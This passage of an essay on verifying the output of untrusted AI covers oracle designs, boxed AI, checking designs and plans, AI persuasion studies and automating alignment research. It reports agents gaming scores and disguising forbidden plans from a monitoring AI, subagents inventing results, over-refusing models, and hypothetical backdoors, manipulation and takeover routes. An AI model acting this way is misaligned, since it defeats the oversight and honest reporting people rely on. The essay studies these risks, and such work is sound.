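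5. If the answer isn't hidden, people read it and use it, and the oracle's reward doesn't depend on it at all.

The oracle has to answer before it has any information about which case it is in. Since only the hidden case affects its reward, its best answer is the one that would be most accurate if nobody read it. Frightening depositors can't increase its reward, because they never see the forecast in the hidden case. Its reward also doesn't fall if it warns of a flood that people then prevent.

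People can ask this oracle for a number, a date or even a long text, as long as something will happen by the deadline that a computer can compare with the answer, and would happen even if nobody read the answer. They can't ask what will happen once they have read the answer, or which answer would be best for them to read. They also can't have a long discussion with the oracle to clarify what they mean. They could in principle ask about 2040, but the oracle would get its reward for a hidden answer only in 2040.

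Some requests for advice fit these limits if people first commit to a plan. *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, considers how to choose among a million AI safety projects. People promise that if the answer is hidden, they will fund two random teams for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle to predict which team would beat others most consistently. The promise applies only if the answer is hidden, so people who read the answer can fund the team it names.

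If one answer in 100 is hidden, 100 one-year questions produce only about one reward to learn from, and people have to do without that answer even if they badly need it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the oracle plans as if its answer will be hidden, so people never have to hide one. But they then have no hidden cases for testing its accuracy.

People may not accept the loss of an answer. Rubi and Johannes expect them to ask again in different words. If they read the second answer, it can influence the event used to score the first, which brings back the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent this, people would have to agree in advance not to ask again, and keep to that even when the matter is urgent.

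A second oracle can cause the same trouble. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its forecast but people will read the other's. Each therefore has to predict how the market will react to the other forecast, and both may predict the same price, which comes true only because they both predict it.

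Even an honest oracle could pass on a dangerous message. A commenter on *Contest* suggested asking an oracle to predict the most useful message that people would write to their past selves a week later if the oracle's answer stayed hidden. The commenter then saw that a hostile AI could take control during that week and write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to the present. If people also consulted oracles during that week, the message could come from much further in the future. The commenter later agreed that people could prevent such chains by giving up week-long forecasts for a week whenever an answer is hidden, though this would not stop a message from a hostile AI that took control within that first week.

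### The low-bandwidth oracle

The second design lets people read every answer but gives the oracle few to choose from:

1. People write a short list of possible answers and make sure that they could safely act on any of them.
2. The oracle picks one.
3. People act on it.
4. At a fixed date, they measure the result and reward the oracle according to a rule they chose beforehand.

With eight possible answers, the oracle can send only three bits, far too few for a persuasive speech. Its choice can still affect events, as people intend here. In the funding example, the oracle names a team, and people fund that team and another picked at random. The oracle gets its reward if its team does better over the year. A list of a million teams allows about 20 bits, roughly enough to spell a four-letter word.

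This oracle can answer questions that the counterfactual oracle can't, such as which of eight treatments to try next, because its reward can depend on what happens after people follow its advice. But people must be able to list the possible answers beforehand and measure the result by the deadline. They can't ask it for an explanation, a long report or a treatment that isn't on the list.

Splitting a long answer among several oracles is safe only if people can check each part before asking for the next. Otherwise, two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. The one-bit filter for the genie's proofs similarly limited what could get out, but it also checked each proof before reporting "yes". People check the low-bandwidth oracle's choice only after they have acted on it.

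It is also hard to judge whether the list is safe. Funding any of a million teams may look harmless, but one of them might be about to build something disastrous. Commenters on *Contest* raised a worse case, in which a hostile AI is about to take over and would give the oracle the highest possible reward. If one of the listed actions would stop the takeover, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different action.

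### An oracle with other aims

Both designs assume that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current question. If it also cares about later questions, it may choose its current answer so that it gets easier questions later. Rubi and Johannes think training might produce this short-sightedness by default, but they don't know how to make it more likely. One commenter on *Contest* called predicting future research posts "incredibly dangerous" if the oracle had any ulterior motives.

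An unaligned AI has such motives by definition. The counterfactual design doesn't reward it for manipulating people, but it might do so anyway to further its own aims. Because the AI can't tell which answers will be hidden, the hidden ones serve as a random audit, but an audit of such a small sample would probably miss a single lie.

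## A physical design or a plan of action

People check a forecast by waiting, but they usually have to check a design or a plan by carrying it out. If an AI designs a medicine, someone has to make it and eventually give it to a patient. This can be a strong test, because a useless drug will fail however well the AI argues for it. But it also means doing part of what the AI proposed before knowing whether it is safe. (A few designs escape this problem because people can state them as mathematical problems and ask for a proof.)

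### Proteins that stick to a target

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude designed small proteins, called binders, to attach to 15 such target proteins. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran specialised design programs and picked the best candidates, with no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the binders and measured whether they attached to their targets.

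Of the 1,320 designs, 354 worked, or about 27%, compared with 10–15% in a typical project of this kind. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. People could identify the 354 without following Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the designs and laboratory data, so others can repeat the measurements.

Even a measurement this simple can give inconclusive results, as it did for a sixteenth target, which Anthropic left out because it clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately.

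A protein can also pass the test and still be harmful. The companies measured whether each binder attached to its target, which doesn't show whether it also attaches to something vital or provokes the immune system. Anthropic calls strong binding only the first step towards a drug. The test also leaves the AI many designs to choose from. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so if any of them would work at five places in a binder, the AI could choose among 3.2 million versions that all attach to the target.

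### An enzyme system with no known function

A month later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude found the system in nature rather than designing it, but people still needed a laboratory to test the finding.

The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database for unusual enzymes of this type. They found more than 200,000, looked more closely at about 3,500 and chose the 20 most interesting. A copy of Claude noticed a long series of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for one of these, in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats in bacteria had led scientists to CRISPR,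 the defence system they later turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active while the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that they appear as separate pieces of RNA. This suggests that the repeats have a function, which is still unknown.

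Some people reacted to the CRISPR-like system Anthropic announced as if it were already known to edit genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that he suspected it was a new way of editing genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who wasn't involved, called the results interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain how the system works. No peer-reviewed journal had published them.

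Laboratory tests also can't establish who made the discovery. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and Anthropic said only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a partner protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". His group says it had studied the system for four years, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that Claude's discovery came from this work.

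This dispute matters for safety because people use such results to judge what an AI can do by itself. More experiments on the enzyme won't settle it, since they would come out the same wherever the idea came from. The records of Claude's work are better evidence, and Yoon and colleagues say they show that Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly. But Anthropic holds those records, and the Copenhagen group would have good reason to want an outsider to examine them.

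### Letting a machine do the judging

An AI can't use persuasion to change a laboratory measurement, which gives measurements a great advantage over human judges. The AI researcher Michael Cohen used this point to defend a design for a boxed AI whose only goal is the rewards it receives during a single session. A human operator sits with the AI in a sealed room and hands out the rewards, and the session ends if the operator leaves.

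Wei Dai objected that such an AI would give the answers that sound best to the operator. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, the AI has a reason to say no, because a "yes" would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards.

Cohen accepted that the operator can reward only what they can judge without leaving, but he pointed out that some tasks don't need an operator. An automatic system could read the AI's output as the recipe for a protein, make the protein, measure how it behaves and set the reward accordingly. Parts of this now exist. Adaptyv Bio describes a loop in which an AI designs thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory makes and measures them, and the AI learns from the data.

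The drawback is that a machine now makes whatever the AI describes, possibly before any person has looked at it. Cohen said that his example calls for re-examining how well the box is sealed. Yudkowsky's standard story of an AI takeover starts in much the same way, with an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the results. Automatic testing is therefore safest for molecules that people already have good reason to think harmless, and a boxed AI's designs don't come with that assurance.

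The check is also weaker if the AI reads the results. In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a laboratory's tests of a chemical sample. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory had found 96.33%. Claude also reported that four signals had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its work and corrected this to two. In this case people could compare Claude's reading with the laboratory's. If a dishonest AI designs a compound and interprets the only measurement of it, it can report any result unless someone keeps the raw data and has them analysed separately.

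### The fusion plant

A design can pass its test and still lead to disaster. In an example by John Wentworth, someone asks a future language model to design a fusion power plant, and the plant works. The design would also help people build a bomb, but nobody asks about that, and the plant's owner shares the plans. The AI doesn't need to be hostile for this to happen, because it does exactly what the owner asked for.

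People could ask the AI which questions to ask. Wentworth thinks this fails for several reasons, any of which would be enough. Suppose the AI suggests the bomb question, then answers that the plant is safe and explains why. People who can't evaluate the explanation are no better off. They may also trust the explanation too much, just as newspaper readers notice mistakes in articles about their own field but still believe the rest of the paper. And an AI trained to suggest good questions may learn to suggest ones that only look good to its trainers.

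A commenter wondered about asking the AI a broader question, such as whether sharing the plans is a good idea. This helps if the AI is honest, because the question covers dangers the owner hasn't thought of, but a dishonest AI can just say yes.

The bomb may be too obvious a danger to illustrate Wentworth's argument well. Governments have worried about the military uses of nuclear technology since the 1940s, so someone would almost certainly ask whether a new type of reactor could help make a weapon. His argument is stronger for dangers that don't have a long history.

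People could also ask several AIs to look for dangerous uses. As with bugs in software, experts can confirm a danger once an AI has found it, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there are no dangers. A successful search also creates a problem, because the evidence that the plant is dangerous is a set of instructions for a bomb.

### Wanted and unwanted effects

The plant's owner needs only one measurement to find out whether it produces more power than it uses. "The plant has no dangerous effects" is an absence claim about every use anyone might make of the design. Most designs and plans have both sides:

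| Request | Wanted effect | An effect to rule out | Step that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medicine | Cures an infection | Damages an organ years later | Giving it to millions of people |
| A fusion plant | Produces power | Helps someone build a bomb | Publishing the plans |
| Mosquitoes with a gene that spreads through the wild population | Fewer cases of malaria | Harms other species | Releasing them |
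| A bus timetable | Shorter journeys | Strands night-shift workers | None |

Trials give limited protection against unwanted effects. If 1,000 patients take a medicine and none has a serious reaction, as many as 3,000 in a million could still have one, by the same arithmetic as for the thousand audited oracle answers. A trial can also miss effects that the doctors don't test for. For example, testing the patients' blood for a year won't reveal damage that shows up only in their children.

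### Trials that people can undo

The last column of the table matters at least as much as the others. People can try the bus timetable for a month and return to the old one if the new one works badly. They can't undo the release of the mosquitoes, though they can study them in cages first.

Suppose a new device harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 100 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing this. A second trial with 10,000 users would harm about ten and almost certainly reveal the problem. Selling the device to a million people straight away would harm about 1,000. Increasing the number of users in stages therefore works well for faults that appear at a steady rate and soon after use.

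An AI that wants to cause harm would avoid faults like that. If it knows that a trial lasts one year, it could design a bridge coating that fails after five. Engineers can speed up ordinary wear with heat and salt water, but this may not trigger a reaction designed to start under other conditions. A trial in one city also can't show what happens when every city does the same thing. A pension fund that follows an AI's advice to sell an asset during a crisis may save its members a lot of money, but a thousand funds following the same advice could cause a crash.

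Wentworth argues that trial and error works only if people can repair each mistake before the next attempt. If they act on malicious advice even once, they may be unable to try again, for instance because they have handed the AI control of the tests.

### Refusing what nobody understands

One way to avoid bad surprises is to refuse every design that people can't fully understand. Paul Christiano described the drawback in a 2018 interview. In his example, an AI proposes a way to build a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse it, but then they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

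Approving a design for a particle accelerator may well be reasonable. The most likely failure is a very expensive machine that doesn't work, and physicists can test its parts before they build the whole. People could also ask for a design they can understand, even if it's less powerful, and they would then know roughly how much power they gave up by being cautious. Deciding whether to approve a design is much harder when it is for something that spreads by itself.

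Caution is also harder when others aren't cautious. Christiano thought that people can't take AI slowly because their rivals won't, and that a country ten years ahead in technology would end up with a larger share of the world's resources. He guessed that without this competition the problem might be about a third as large, and that some of it would remain because most people would still want the benefits quickly. A laboratory that refuses every design it can't understand may lose its lead to one that accepts them, and in that case its refusal would protect people only for a while.

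### Checking a plan before anyone uses it

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher and colleague of Yudkowsky, asks how people about to launch an AGI could know that it would probably bring the world safely through the most dangerous period. One possible answer, which he calls *output evaluation*, is that the AI only writes a plan, and people review it and become confident enough in it that the AI's aims no longer matter. This is the physical equivalent of checking a factorisation. Soares thinks this can't work for plans powerful enough to make a difference.

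Yudkowsky made the same claim in 2022, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To save the world, an AI would have to do something that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His deliberately crude example is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on.
2. If people already knew how to do this, they wouldn't need the AI. Its plan must therefore depend on something they don't know.
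3. People then can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.
4. So they can't check it before they use it, and if it's bad they won't get a second chance.

Christiano replied the same month that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about this and clearly overconfident, because verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. He also disliked the idea that a single decisive act has to save the world, and expected AI to help through many smaller contributions.

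The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is the move from the second step to the third and fourth. People often check ideas they couldn't have come up with. In 1971, doctors in a refugee camp in India ran short of the intravenous fluids they used to treat cholera, and gave patients a drink of water, sugar and salt instead. Fewer than 4% of these patients died, compared with up to 30% before. A doctor who had no idea that sugar helps the gut absorb salt and water could have seen within days that the treatment worked. The treatment has since saved millions of lives, so a plan can be both powerful and easy to check.

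But the doctors could give the drink to one patient at a time and stop after the first few if it was harmful. A plan to destroy all the world's AI chips can't be tested this way, because a trial on a few of them would warn everyone else. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for plans that have to work on the whole world at the first attempt.

Christiano's evidence from research and development has the opposite limit. Engineers verify most of their work by building it and trying it out, and much less by reading plans. Their experience is a good reason to expect that people can check an AI's designs when failures are small and repairable. It's a poor guide to whether they could approve a single irreversible plan by reading it, particularly one from an author who wants to deceive them. (Wentworth's examples of faulty household goods, discussed earlier, raise similar doubts about checking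 in everyday life.)

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the help people need can come in small pieces. If ten separate contributions each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, about 11% of the original risk is left, and people could test each contribution before using it. But this takes time, and Yudkowsky expects that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. Small contributions are of little use if they arrive after that, or if the AI sabotages one that the others depend on.

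Soares adds that a real plan branches depending on what happens, rather than following a fixed sequence. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, and use the results to decide how to make tiny machines. It can't specify in advance exactly what it will do, because that depends on what it finds. If the plan has 20 decisions and each depends on which of three results comes up, there are about 3.5 billion ways it could go. Nobody can review them all, so approving such a plan means trusting the AI's later decisions.

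This objection is convincing against approving the whole plan at the start, but weaker if people approve one step at a time. After each experiment, they can look at the result, ask the AI for only the next step, and decide whether to take it. They then review 20 steps instead of 3.5 billion paths. The work goes more slowly, and 20 steps that each look harmless could still add up to something harmful, but reviewers know the results so far and can stop the work.

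Soares also gives an example in which the AI hands over one enormous string of instructions instead of a tree. When decoded, the instructions make DNA for a factory that builds other factories. Reviewers would have to confirm that they do this and nothing else. The laboratory tests of Claude's binders, a far simpler product, checked whether the binders did what they were meant to do, but left open whether they did anything else.

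### Advice that works by persuading

Some plans, such as a war strategy or a national constitution, can't be usefully tested before they are adopted. People accept or reject them mostly on the strength of the arguments, so it matters how persuasive AI is and how well people recognise bad advice.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter as evidence because people may say they agree with a speaker just to be polite, but giving money costs them something. A donation still doesn't show that the donor was right to give, since the same skill could raise money for a worthless cause.

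An earlier experiment gives some reason to worry about accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. Some models had extra training in persuasion or instructions to use particular techniques. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Nobody had asked the models to lie, so this resembles the effect of training on human approval.

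*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate deception more directly. People took a quiz for money while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. The model did better than the human persuaders in both directions. It raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when arguing for wrong ones, so participants evidently had trouble telling honest arguments from deceptive ones. But the researchers chose which answers the model defended, whereas a deceptive AI would decide for itself when to mislead.

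Professional knowledge doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants realistic business tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. In one task, the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, the kind of advice they gave for a living. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI gave the right recommendation about 84% of the time, and those with AI did so about 19 percentage points less often.

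That experiment had a known right answer, which real business decisions rarely have. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) instead measured how small businesses in Kenya did after their owners were given access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. On average the adviser made no difference. Businesses that had been doing well improved by more than 15%, while those that had been doing badly got about 8% worse. The owners of the struggling businesses may have been less able to recognise good advice, though they also asked about harder problems.

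In both studies the AI gave bad advice only by mistake, so the results show how much bad advice people accept even when nobody is trying to fool them. They would probably accept more from an AI that was deliberately deceiving them. The models were also much weaker than current ones, which give better advice but are more persuasive when they're wrong.

People can reduce the risk by having someone who hasn't talked to the AI make the decision. Cohen suggested something similar for his sealed room. A second operator would watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with only the power to end the session. If the AI still manipulated someone, people could change the arrangement and try again.

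Dai worried less about hypnosis than about the AI giving answers that seem so insightful that the operator wants to spread them. Those answers could do lasting damage if they were wrong, and a second operator who overheard them might well be convinced too. Dai also thought that trying again after each failure is dangerous, because every new attempt gives the AI another chance to find manipulation that people can't recover from. If 1% of successful manipulations are like that, the chance of meeting at least one is 1% after the first but almost 40% after 50. Cohen replied that his AI would have no reason to look for such manipulations, because its only aim is its reward in the room. An unaligned AI with aims outside the room would have a reason to look for them.

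## Research on how to align AI

People could also ask an unaligned AI to help with alignment research. If they can check its work, it could help them build an AI they trust, and they could then take their questions about strategy and government to that AI instead. If they can't check it, they may build a second unaligned AI and believe it is safe.

### Three ways of checking the work

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides alignment research by how people evaluate it: experiments with a measurable target, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work.

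Some alignment research has a measurable target, such as making a chat model flatter people less. If the model agrees with 40% of users' false statements, and a new training method brings this down to 10%, anyone can repeat the questions and confirm the drop. Finding out why the model flatters people is ordinary empirical science. Others can repeat the experiments, but they also have to judge whether the results rule out other explanations. Other questions are conceptual, such as whether an AI that accepts correction while people can switch it off would still accept it once they can't. Nobody can safely test this on a powerful AI, so people have to weigh the arguments.

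The three kinds overlap in practice. Carlsmith notes in a comment on the essay that normal science also needs conceptual thinking, for example to decide which of two measurements is better. He is fairly comfortable with this because people have a decent record of evaluating such thinking in biology, physics and computer science, or at least a better record than in philosophy and futurism.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. They worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a test of today's models implies about a more capable model that nobody can safely test in the same way. Interpreting even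 an experiment with a clear numerical result usually requires this sort of judgement.

### The case for delegating

In 2022 Jan Leike proposed that people first build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI just aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. People would align a system about as good at research as they are, check what it produces, and let each generation help align the next, so they would not have to work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. Leike expects this to work because, in his view, checking work is easier than producing it.

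Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at this. He is most optimistic about research that they can evaluate through experiments, formal proofs or both, and he would have AIs do a huge amount of it before relying on them for conceptual work. If AIs used experiments to develop a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, for example, people could apply it to an AI that offers a philosophical argument about alignment. They would then no longer depend entirely on their own reading of the argument. Carlsmith distinguishes this process-focused evaluation, which concerns how the AI produced the work, from output-focused evaluation of the work itself.

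His conditions are roughly that people can evaluate the research well enough, the AIs don't sabotage it or hold back effort, and developers give it enough time and resources. He thinks any of these could plausibly fail. An unaligned AI fails the second condition almost by definition, so people would have to start with work they can check without trusting the AI.

### The client and the expert

John Wentworth argued against the plan in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Even three lines on a flat page can't all be perpendicular to one another, but the client doesn't know enough geometry to see this. An unscrupulous expert could agree, draw something and collect the fee.

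Wentworth expects that people who delegate alignment to an AI will be like clients who don't know what they need, which questions to ask, or whether what they want is coherent. Trial and error won't help them if they can't tell when something has gone wrong. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. Wentworth has since argued that plausible but worthless research, or "slop", is more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate sabotage.

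The commenter Jonathan Paulson replied that this proves far too much, since most office work is work the boss couldn't do. The head of Apple can't design an iPhone, yet Apple sells good ones. Wentworth answered that delegation usually works for other reasons. The buyer may be able to do each piece of the work, or the product may be standard enough for other experts to notice bad work. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

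Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, thought that a buyer needs no expertise if the result is easy to recognise. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without knowing rocket science. Louis XV of France could not have bought a smallpox vaccine in the same way, because nobody then had a standard method for testing whether a treatment worked. DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that alignment currently resembles the vaccine. A moon landing is also a wanted effect that everyone can see, while "this AI has no hidden aims" is a claim that something is absent.

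People could instead ask the AI for a way to verify alignment, and check that. Wentworth compared this to the client hiring a second expert to plan how she should check the first. She would be no better at judging the plan than the lines, and would do better to pick up a pencil and learn some geometry. DirectedEvolution replied that people could delegate the parts of alignment work they can already check, such as attempts to break a proposed method. This seems right, though such attempts have the same limits as AI critics of software.

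### If people can't recognise a good idea

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that if people know too little to recognise a good solution from an AI, they won't recognise one from a human either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer human research. Wentworth answered that people who hope to delegate alignment usually haven't tried hard to understand it, and that they would become better judges if they did. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, said this didn't describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better placed to automate it. He also argued that if today's researchers could succeed given much more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with the help of many AIs of about human ability.

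Byrnes's objection assumes that human and AI mistakes are about equally hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot. Training an AI on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. AIs also make mistakes that a human wouldn't. For instance, an AI might put a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who has only checked human work may not think to look at the file name. AIs can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

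The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed Wentworth's post and found it uncharitable to the people it criticises. She argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and that if this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone who hadn't. She expected delegation to help somewhat if people move one step at a time, think for a long time about each proposal, and have strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless company might instead ask its own AI for a plan and get a reckless plan.

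Another commenter, aysja, doubted that an AI could be clever enough to solve new scientific problems but not clever enough to deceive its users if it tried, as the plan requires. The range of ability that would meet both conditions probably differs between kinds of research, since deceiving someone about a measured drop in flattery takes more cleverness than deceiving them about an argument.

### Ten failures with a score

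The most favourable evidence for delegation comes from research with measurable targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery (sycophancy) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve much smaller models.

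For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that fault, using test questions the agent never saw. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

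(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 50%, 40% and 30% give about 39%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, so agents couldn't do well by fixing only one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

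The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also beat the untrained models on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Another AI then invented new situations to provoke the fault and graded the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The grade for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The grade for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, so a method can reduce a fault and still leave much of it in place.

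### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the human participants earned $150 an hour.

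Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was far from equal. The humans had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could see their scores and improve their methods. For three of the faults, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero. This suggests that a first attempt can do very badly because of details that a trial run would have exposed.

The AI result is also the highest of roughly 150 scores for each fault, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high by chance. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

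Chen and colleagues found that rerunning the agents with the human ideas as starting points didn't improve the results, and suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already chosen the faults, picked and inspected the benchmarks, and written the rules, which involves much of the judgement that alignment research requires.

### Methods that only look effective

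These measures would catch some methods that improve the scores without making a model safer, because scoring several benchmarks together exposes narrow fixes. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2% on a second and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

A model can also look safe by refusing to help with anything. When agents optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that caused too many refusals closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 95% on another. The acceptable methods closed 29% and 43%. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues caught these methods because they had thought to test for excessive refusal.

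Other checks were weaker. The ability tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A higher benchmark score didn't always mean safer behaviour in the invented situations. For deception, the winning method did no better in those situations than a mid-ranked one, and one of the lowest-ranked methods had a positive benchmark score but left the model more deceptive than it had been without any training.

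Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten cases an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that approved its code. The researchers detected no cheating in the winning methods. They add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the count is weak evidence of what a determined agent could get past them.

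A deceptive AI could train a model to misbehave in a way no benchmark covers. For example, the model might be honest in every ordinary conversation and lie only after a particular rare phrase. It would then do well on the known benchmarks, the secret one and almost any invented situation. The main protection would be the AI that reads each method's code before training, but that AI was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. If it shared the aims of the AI that wrote the method, it could let the method through.

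Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to Leike's plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one general index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Here the agent optimised directly for the invented-situations test, so the test no longer provided independent evidence. The result is still encouraging for faults that people know how to measure, but it gives no information about how an AI behaves where people have no measure.

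### Two papers their judges rejected

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed too much for its predictions to be reliable. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and further computing for experiments. In each case, one of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

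The agents did the engineering without help, except for one software fault that people had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers mainly criticised the agents' judgement. In the personas paper, the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, and the reviewer called its experiments and methods "bizarre". In the other paper, the agent tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was available inside the model. The reviewer called this a kind of "proof by example". Both papers were also very hard to read. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures partly to the first day, when the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. Both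 agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. So the papers were mostly honest, and experts could see that they were bad. This is mildly reassuring about slop in 2026, at least when a specialist reads it closely.

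The reviewers had spent months on the same questions before they saw the agents' papers, and few new questions will have a reviewer who already knows so much about the answer. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in such depth takes days, which is one reason they could study only two papers. If each review takes three working days, one person would need about 19 years to review the 1,601 methods in the other study as closely.

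The study has other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one of the two tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures, but newer models may do better.

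### How far reviewers agree

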